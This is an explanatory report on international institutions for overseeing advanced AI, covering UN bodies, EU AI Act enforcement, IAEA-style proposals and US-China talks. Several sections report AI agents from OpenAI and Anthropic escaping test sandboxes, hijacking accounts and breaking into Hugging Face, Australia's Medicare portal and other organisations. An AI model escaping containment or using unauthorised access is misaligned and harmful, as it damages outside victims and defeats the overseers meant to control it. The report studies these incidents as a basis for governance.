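# International institutions for advanced AI: oversight, free expression and decentralised development

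## Advanced AI and the bodies that oversee it now

International AI governance is the attempt by states to agree on, and sometimes enforce, common terms for developing and using artificial intelligence. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models and sell access to them worldwide, so a fault in a model made in one country can cause harm in another. Some of the systems are agents, which act on computers by themselves. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an agent run by the American company OpenAI had reached non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for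 AI agent identity and accountability?*.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developing advanced AI starts with computer chips. Very few firms can design or manufacture the most advanced ones, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Outsiders can therefore see this stage more easily than any later one. A government can refuse an export licence for chips or require owners to register large data centres.

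Training comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. During training the network predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), software measures the error, and a small adjustment to the weights makes the same error less likely. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP, and a common rule of thumb puts it at

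FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵. Only the second exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. This is an example of a capability threshold, a level of ability, or of compute as a stand-in for ability, at which extra duties begin. Regulators like compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while ability only becomes clear afterwards. But compute is a rough stand-in, and the EU is reviewing its threshold, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

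A newly trained network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks such as programming where software can check the result. This stage largely determines the model's tone and refusals, including how it discusses an election and whether it will explain how to pick a lock. An authority that wanted to change what a model says would focus on post-training or on the filters that developers place around the finished model, and would not need to control the chips.

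Developers then test the model, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. They look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided, and for unintended behaviour. An outside authority can demand the results, send its own testers or require independent ones. The incidents of summer 2026 happened at this stage. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Biometric Update noted that no customer had yet received the systems involved.

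Most frontier developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own servers and sell access, so they can change the model, suspend a user or withdraw it entirely. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's involvement. An authority can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

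The last point at which a government can intervene is when a model is in use, and restrictions at that point can affect more people than they target. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update reported.

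### Five powers an international body can hold

An international institution is a standing body created by several states, whatever its powers. A supranational body is an international institution whose decisions bind member states or companies without each state's fresh consent. A European Union regulation, for instance, binds a company in Lisbon without a further vote in Portugal's parliament. Most international institutions are not supranational, and a UN General Assembly resolution generally leaves governments free to do nothing. Treaties are an intermediate case because they legally bind the states that ratify them, but there may be no higher body with the power to give those states orders.

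Five powers, arranged as a ladder, make it easier to compare one body with another.

| Power | What the body may do | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gather evidence and publish it | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Recommend | Propose standards or policies that states may decline | World Health Organization guidelines |
| Verify | Check, by inspection, records or technical means, that a party keeps its obligations | Nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
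| Permit | Decide whether an activity or product may go ahead or must stop | EU authorisation of new medicines |
| Build | Develop the technology itself | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

A body does not have to climb the rungs in order. A joint laboratory could build models without having any say over anyone else's, and a panel of scientists may influence policy more than a regulator that nobody obeys. A body's rung also does not determine what its power covers. A body that can permit or forbid might apply a capability rule, about what a model can do, or a content rule, about what it may say or show.

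### The United Nations

The UN's two AI bodies have limited roles by design. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the AI Advisory Body of experts that the UN Secretary-General convened, proposed both. The report examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. In response, it recommended a "light, agile structure" centred on shared knowledge and regular talks.

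The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, drawing on existing research about the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. They must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution gives them no right to enter laboratories or demand documents, and their remit excludes military AI.

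The Assembly chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates and approved them by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. It has since described the Hugging Face escape as among "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI systems, as quoted by Biometric Update. Governments can choose whether to act on such findings.

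The Global Dialogue on AI Governance barely reaches the second rung. It is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and civil society compare approaches to subjects including safety, human rights and open models. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) count it as part of a growing convergence on governance grounded in human rights, though they write as advocates whose own organisation had proposed an international panel. The meeting's formal output is a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Both bodies then face a review in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may decide whether to continue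 them.

### The safety institutes and the Council of Europe

National bodies hold most of the technical expertise. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 (now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and others followed. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU but not China, launched an international network of such bodies in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025.

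The members run joint tests and try to agree on how to measure a model's abilities, which is difficult because a change of prompt or language can change the result. On the ladder, the network informs and at most recommends methods. Some members do work that resembles verification, especially the British institute, which examines frontier models before release with the developers' consent. The network cannot compel a company to grant access, and its members have not yet made an agreement for it to verify.

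The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States. The treaty binds states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state chooses how to apply those duties to private companies, and may exempt activities that protect its national security. The convention does not create a supranational body. A conference of the parties can discuss how states carry out the treaty and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot order a company to do anything.

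### The European Union

The EU comes closest to being a working supranational regulator of AI models. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risks of large-scale harm that the Commission lists: cyberattacks, loss of human control over models, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, harmful manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental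 rights relate more to what a model says than to what it can do.

The European Commission can first demand documents and information. If those prove insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under *Article 92* (European Commission edition), it may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under the more detailed rules in the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), that access can extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require a company to switch off logging that would let the company trace what the evaluators do.

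*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, then allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine, which Article 101 of the Act caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can issue an interim order that keeps a model off the market.

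This puts the EU on the third rung and partly on the fourth. Developers can release a model without EU approval, so this is not a licensing system, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the first step. In late August 2026 it sent two sets of binding requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents.

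In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already referred to an investigation of the two companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, was more guarded. She told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations is "also possible", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her wording suggests that the Commission had not yet opened one. By early December there was no public report of a model evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under these powers. An evaluation could happen without publicity, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence against an evaluation than against a fine.

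Limited capacity and gaps in incident reporting may hold the Commission back. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission has since announced 38 more staff, and in September it was still working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen admitted that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies must report them.

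The other is the law itself. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the summer's escapes happened during testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the escapes out of the Commission's reach. That is uncertain, because providers already have duties before release, including notifying the Commission while they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the lawyers are right, the strongest regulator in the field has the least authority over the stage at which the most alarming failures of 2026 occurred.

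Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Few people would defend such output, but the ban means that the AI Office, which polices cyber risk and loss of control, also helps enforce a rule about what a system may produce.

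None of these bodies trains frontier models or can license them worldwide. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution with stronger powers. Any such institution has to serve three aims. Oversight means that someone other than the developer can check, and if necessary stop, a model that might cause severe harm across borders. Free expression means that people can use AI to seek and share facts and opinions without a central authority deciding which views a model may express. Decentralised development means that many independent groups, in many countries, can still build, study and change capable models.

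## The international bodies proposed, and the governments for and against them

Most existing bodies can only inform or recommend. Researchers began designing stronger ones well before the incidents of summer 2026, and current proposals still draw heavily on papers from 2023.

### Four models, then seven

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sorted the options into four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics, among them Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. They listed tasks that might need doing internationally, such as setting safety standards or sharing access to models, and asked which of them fit together in one organisation. They left the consequences of refusal largely open, so the table's column on refusal gives what each design implies.

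| Model | Who takes part | What it may demand | If someone refuses | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientists from many countries, with governments on the main decision-making bodies | Nothing | No consequence | Inform |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society | Adoption of safety standards; perhaps reports or inspections | Possible loss of access to AI technology, computing power or markets | Recommend, perhaps verify |
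| Frontier AI Collaborative | States and companies in a public-private partnership | Security and peaceful-use commitments from members | Exclusion from the shared technology | Build |
| AI Safety Project | Leading researchers, with support from governments, companies and civil society | Access to companies' models, by negotiated agreement | The research goes on without that model | Closest to build, though it develops safety techniques |

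The UN's scientific panel now does much of the work that Ho and colleagues proposed for the Commission. They doubted that such a body could reach a consensus quickly, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had 234 scientists from 66 states and 14,000 papers to draw on for a recent assessment. Governments have more room to sway the conclusions in their favour when the science is less settled.

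The Governance Organization matters most for oversight, and its strength would depend on how closely it monitored its members. In the mildest version, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stricter version would follow the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, or the International Civil Aviation Organization. Both check whether countries have adopted good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive version, the organization would look for large data centres and inspect them. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive, because states fear that rivals will cheat undetected and that inspectors will pass secrets to those rivals.

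A state might still join to gain access to advanced models or computing power, or to avoid losing customers. Other countries could bar AI products from states that stay out, as they already bar flights from places that lack aviation certification. The pressure need not be formal, since many states outside the Financial Action Task Force have adopted its money-laundering standards out of self-interest.

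A central problem for the Collaborative is that sharing models widely also spreads the danger, because a model that can find and repair weaknesses in a power grid's software can probably exploit them too. The Safety Project depends on companies opening their most valuable models to outsiders, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that most need them.

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and grouped them by function into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of policy, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. They also gathered 35 precedents that writers on AI commonly cite and 24 that are rarely explored. The designs by Ho and colleagues fall under five of the seven models. The other two cover bodies that respond to emergencies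 and forums in which governments work towards a common policy, such as the International Agency for AI that Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed.

The enforcement proposals range from a registry of advanced chips to a UN-backed control agency for containing AI. Turchin and others, who proposed the agency, describe it as "functionally equivalent to a world government". Carlos Gutierrez proposed something in between, an organisation that could issue alerts about a dangerous system, much as Interpol issues red notices for wanted people. Developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board.

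The proposals also differ in what the bodies' powers would cover. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the four-model paper, separately proposed a global body that AI companies would fund and that could order changes to generative models or halt their use. Its remit would cover every aspect of these models that relates to "the public good". That is much broader than a power to stop models that can carry out cyberattacks, because much of what a chatbot says about politics or health also relates to the public good.

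The forty-nine proposals are evidence of interest among researchers and campaigners, but a poor guide to what governments will accept. Maas and Villalobos warned that states now tend to extend existing organisations, and that the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The most often cited precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If they find a breach, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, and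 its record of catching violators is mixed.

Two features of this arrangement matter for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, full inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the countries that are furthest ahead. The nuclear agency also gained its powers slowly. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only after the 1968 treaty, and received stronger verification powers in 1997, 40 years after it was founded.

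In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The word usually means AI far beyond human experts in most fields, although the Trump administration now uses it for AI in general. They wanted an international authority over every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them, which puts it on both the verify and permit rungs. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries would then make them law, and tracking computing power and energy use would help reveal large projects. They did not say who would sit on the authority or what would happen to a country that kept its inspectors out. They rejected an outright ban, which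 they thought would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

Altman later made a milder proposal in the *Financial Times* on 2 July 2026, calling for a "simple framework" with a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) thought this better than leaving each country to improvise, but objected that he had left out the UN.

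Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, has moved in a similar direction. Maas and Villalobos describe his earlier plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which would police red lines against weapons that kill without meaningful human control and systems that people might be unable to control or contain. The agency would also write safety standards, trace "rogue" AI to those responsible, and enforce its rules in graduated steps.

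The agency that Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall proposed in July 2026 has the same name but fewer powers. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common methods for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments train regulators, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could start it without waiting for a universal treaty. Chesterman and Hall wrote that it would not license every model, which leaves open whether it might license some. They named no penalty for refusal, so the agency they describe would inform and recommend. Both had served on the UN's AI Advisory Body, and what they learned there about the limits of agreement may explain the lighter design, though they do not say so.

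Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an international agency that would let a country accumulate large amounts of computing power only if it signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices. The proposal, which the Future of Life Institute outlined in *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), would bar countries that refused from importing the chips. Belfield also proposes a joint international laboratory, but the import rule could work without one. The rule would have real force because so few countries control the chip supply.

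However, the United States is one of those countries. American companies design many of the chips, and American export rules determine who may buy them. An import ban would therefore most constrain states that have little frontier AI, and it would need the cooperation of a government that opposes international control. The United States already restricts access to chips on its own. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and China objected.

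Another proposal that Maas and Villalobos review, by Robert Trager and others, would certify countries instead of companies. Each state would keep its own AI regulator and the power to permit or forbid models, and an international organisation would check whether the regulator met a common standard. Certified states would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones and against products with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. National officials would inspect companies, so company secrets would be less likely to leak abroad.

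Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that this approach would work well for AI. Among those cited by Maas and Villalobos, Stewart argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they safeguard uranium, and that a better model is the IAEA's lesser-known advisory missions, which assess whether a country is ready to run a nuclear programme. Drexel and Depp think that states would never agree to such intense oversight, even if it were technically possible. Howard opposes the aim itself, arguing that central control over frontier models would favour laboratories that are already powerful and malicious actors who steal from them.

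### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan had not signed, though other leaders could still add their names.

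The signatories addressed a different request to each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluations.
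- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The last request is worded cautiously, since to "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or only agreeing on methods for national inspectors to use. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting but would have no stated power to stop the model. On the ladder, this is a body that recommends and might verify. The signatories did not say what would happen to a country or company that refused. They limited the subject to frontier models and dangers such as unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they asked for no common rules on what a model may say.

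Two days later the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told it that no single nation or actor should dominate the technology, and urged governments to cooperate on its risks. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, replied that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He also warned that dialogue at the UN must not "drift towards global governance". He thus went further than rejecting a licensing authority, treating even a discussion forum as a possible first step towards one.

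The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while those of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, The Brussels Times reported in November. All of them have money at stake. A slowdown could protect a company with a leading model from competitors, and fast growth increases Nvidia's chip sales. Their positions are therefore weak evidence about whether an international body would work, but they do show that the industry is not united in support of the American government's position.

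On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados that the UN organised with the island's government, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. He spoke of comparable assessments and shared terms that would let different national systems work together, rather than one model for every country, as WAM reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

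The summit produced a political appeal but no binding rules or firm funding. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries develop AI expertise, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the closing declaration named no donors. There was also no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments for an answer.

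In a video message to the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France came closer to proposing a penalty. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security, to gain access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. If governments imposed this condition, they could put pressure on foreign developers without waiting for a new institution.

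### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, have chosen to talk to each other directly. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

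On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda for the US-China AI talks. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep the technology under human control, and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

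Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the principle that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Accounts of the meeting mention no common safety tests, capability thresholds or inspections. The US-China arrangement is on the "inform" rung of the ladder, and it may come to recommend testing methods.

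On the same day, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and bring national rules closer together. That would place it on the lower rungs, and China has not offered foreign inspectors access to its own laboratories under the plan.

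Trump also has a strategic reason for refusing. After the September summit, he said that the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", and he accused China of wanting to stop American progress, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A country that believes it is ahead has a reason to reject limits, however democratic the body that sets them, while one that believes it is behind has a reason to welcome them. The strategic reason would weaken if the lead shrank or if American officials came to see their own models as the greater danger, but neither change would affect the argument from self-government that Kratsios made to the Security Council.

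### The sovereignty objection

Kratsios put the democratic case in one sentence: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He told other countries to do the same for their own people. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rules for AI involve political choices, for example how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research or economic growth.
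2. People who must live under such rules should be able to vote out those who make them.
3. An international body would hand some of these choices to officials whom those people did not elect and cannot remove.
4. So each country's own legislature should make its rules, and governments should cooperate without giving up the final decision.

The objection is stronger for a global forum such as the UN, where governments that jail their critics have the same vote in the General Assembly as governments that hold competitive elections. Even the Finnish-Norwegian call brought together elected leaders and ministers from Gulf monarchies. These governments may well agree that an AI system should not break into a hospital's computers, but they are much less likely to agree on what counts as extremism or misinformation. A body that had to settle such questions would give some authoritarian governments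 a say over speech in democracies.

The usual reply is that AI can harm people who have no vote in the country where it is made. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados considered what should happen if a foreign company's AI agent hacked a local bank, and thought the laboratory that made the model should have to pay. Barbadians have no vote in the country where that laboratory is likely to be, and their parliament cannot send inspectors there. Users outside the United States also had no say in the directive that cut off their access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. If decisions about AI stay national, most countries will often have to accept those made in Washington or Beijing.

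This reply shows that national legislatures cannot handle the whole problem alone, but not that a supranational regulator should take over, because countries can also deal with cross-border harm through mutual promises. Mottley herself wants a national measure, under which Barbados would buy foreign AI only if its government had an emergency switch. A small customer may struggle to obtain such terms, and the switch would not stop an agent that Barbados had never bought.

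A treaty to admit inspectors can also be an act of self-government, if an elected parliament ratifies it and keeps the right to withdraw. Trager's certification scheme goes further towards meeting the objection, since each legislature would still write its own law. Defenders of sovereignty can answer that AI changes too quickly for a fixed treaty, so the body would need to revise its standards without returning to every parliament. Important choices would gradually move to the body's staff and its larger members. A country may also be unable to withdraw in practice if it would lose access to chips or markets.

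The objection is therefore strongest against a body that can write new binding rules by majority vote, especially if those rules cover what models say. It is much weaker against inspectors who check obligations that each state has accepted, and hardly applies to a panel that publishes evidence. Kratsios tries to extend the objection to the weaker bodies by warning that they could drift into stronger ones. That would depend partly on whether a body's founders required a new treaty, ratified at home, before it could take on further powers.

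### A body without the United States and China

American opposition makes a global inspectorate unlikely in the near term, and China has not offered to submit to one. Other countries could still go ahead without them, as Chesterman and Hall want. They suggest that Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states, among others, have enough interest and ability to start.

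Such a coalition would have little direct power over most frontier developers. Inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou unless the government or the company lets them in. The coalition could not seize a data centre, block a model that a company used only internally, or order either government to report a large training run. Ho and colleagues thought it might be especially important for governance to reach countries with frontier companies. They also thought that a coalition that starts as a small club of like-minded states can decide faster, but that outsiders may be less willing to join rules they did not help to write.

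The coalition's influence would come from its customers. The EU already uses its market in this way through the AI Act, and a larger group of countries could ask for the same tests and incident reports. A developer might then run those tests on every version of a model instead of preparing a separate version for each region. But a company can also keep a model out of the coalition's markets. Conditions on sales do least to address failures before release, such as the escape of agents during testing in summer 2026.

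A coalition might also have some influence over chips. The Netherlands signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and is home to ASML, which makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Ho and colleagues noted that the Dutch had joined the United States and Japan in restricting exports of this equipment to China. Applying the same controls to American companies would be a far more hostile step against an ally, and no signatory has suggested it.

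An international body's most practical work may lie in countries that use frontier AI without building it. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill presented in Barbados (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). Such a body could train more teams and warn them all when one country discovers a dangerous fault. It could also test models in languages that developers neglect. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said models perform worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and UA.News adds that they may also be less safe in those languages.

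None of this requires permission from the US or Chinese government, except any access to unreleased models. It would help other governments notice the consequences of a reckless training run in either country earlier and limit the damage, though it would not prevent the run. It would also give inspectors tested methods if the two governments later agreed to let them in.

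## The argument for central oversight and its weak points

The sovereignty objection concerns who should have the final say over AI. The case for central oversight begins with a practical claim, that separate national governments cannot keep the technology safe however well each of them is run. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can cause serious harm across borders.
2. Competition punishes a developer or state that is more cautious than its rivals.
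3. No state can correct this alone.
4. A common body can detect cheating and deter it.
5. The costs of such a body are smaller than the harms it would prevent.

If all five claims are true, states should create an international body that can inspect frontier development and act on what it finds. The first three show only that countries need to cooperate in some way. The case for an inspectorate also depends on the last two, which are the least certain.

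### Harm across borders: the incidents of 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, as Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, called the FBI, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs that weekend, and the two companies first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said this account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

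The direct victims were Hugging Face and at least two of its users. OpenAI's agents had taken over the users' accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the evidence months later. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, though researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Hugging Face's chief executive had to ask OpenAI publicly for its complete records (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

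In Australia, nobody outside OpenAI noticed the breach of the Medicare statistics portal until the company reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents the government gave parliament. An agent broke into the portal on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

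OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

The best objection to the first premise is that the damage was small. Human hackers have done Australians far more harm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a 2022 breach at the phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers, and that one at the insurer Medibank two months later affected about 9.7 million. Governments did not create an international inspectorate in response to those breaches.

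However, AI developers are easier to inspect than criminals, who hide, because a developer has a known address and keeps records that an inspector could read. The problem also extended beyond two victims, as OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The incidents are good evidence that a fault in one company's tests can affect other countries, but much weaker evidence of serious harm, which depends on what more capable agents might do.

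The clearest difference an international inspector would have made is that Australia would have learned of the breach sooner. Under a rule requiring companies to report a breach within three days of identifying it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A single, well-known contact point might also have saved some of the nine days the message took to get from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office. But the three-day deadline would have started only once OpenAI identified the breach, which took almost eight weeks.

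It is less certain that inspection would have prevented the attack. An inspector could have checked before the tests began whether the test environment was properly isolated. An inspector who spotted the May activity could also have demanded a halt before July, and Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching it could have prevented the larger attack. Yet OpenAI's staff had the same records and missed the warning, so occasional visits would probably have missed it too. The company is now reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using its own AI models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An inspectorate would need similar resources to review the data independently.

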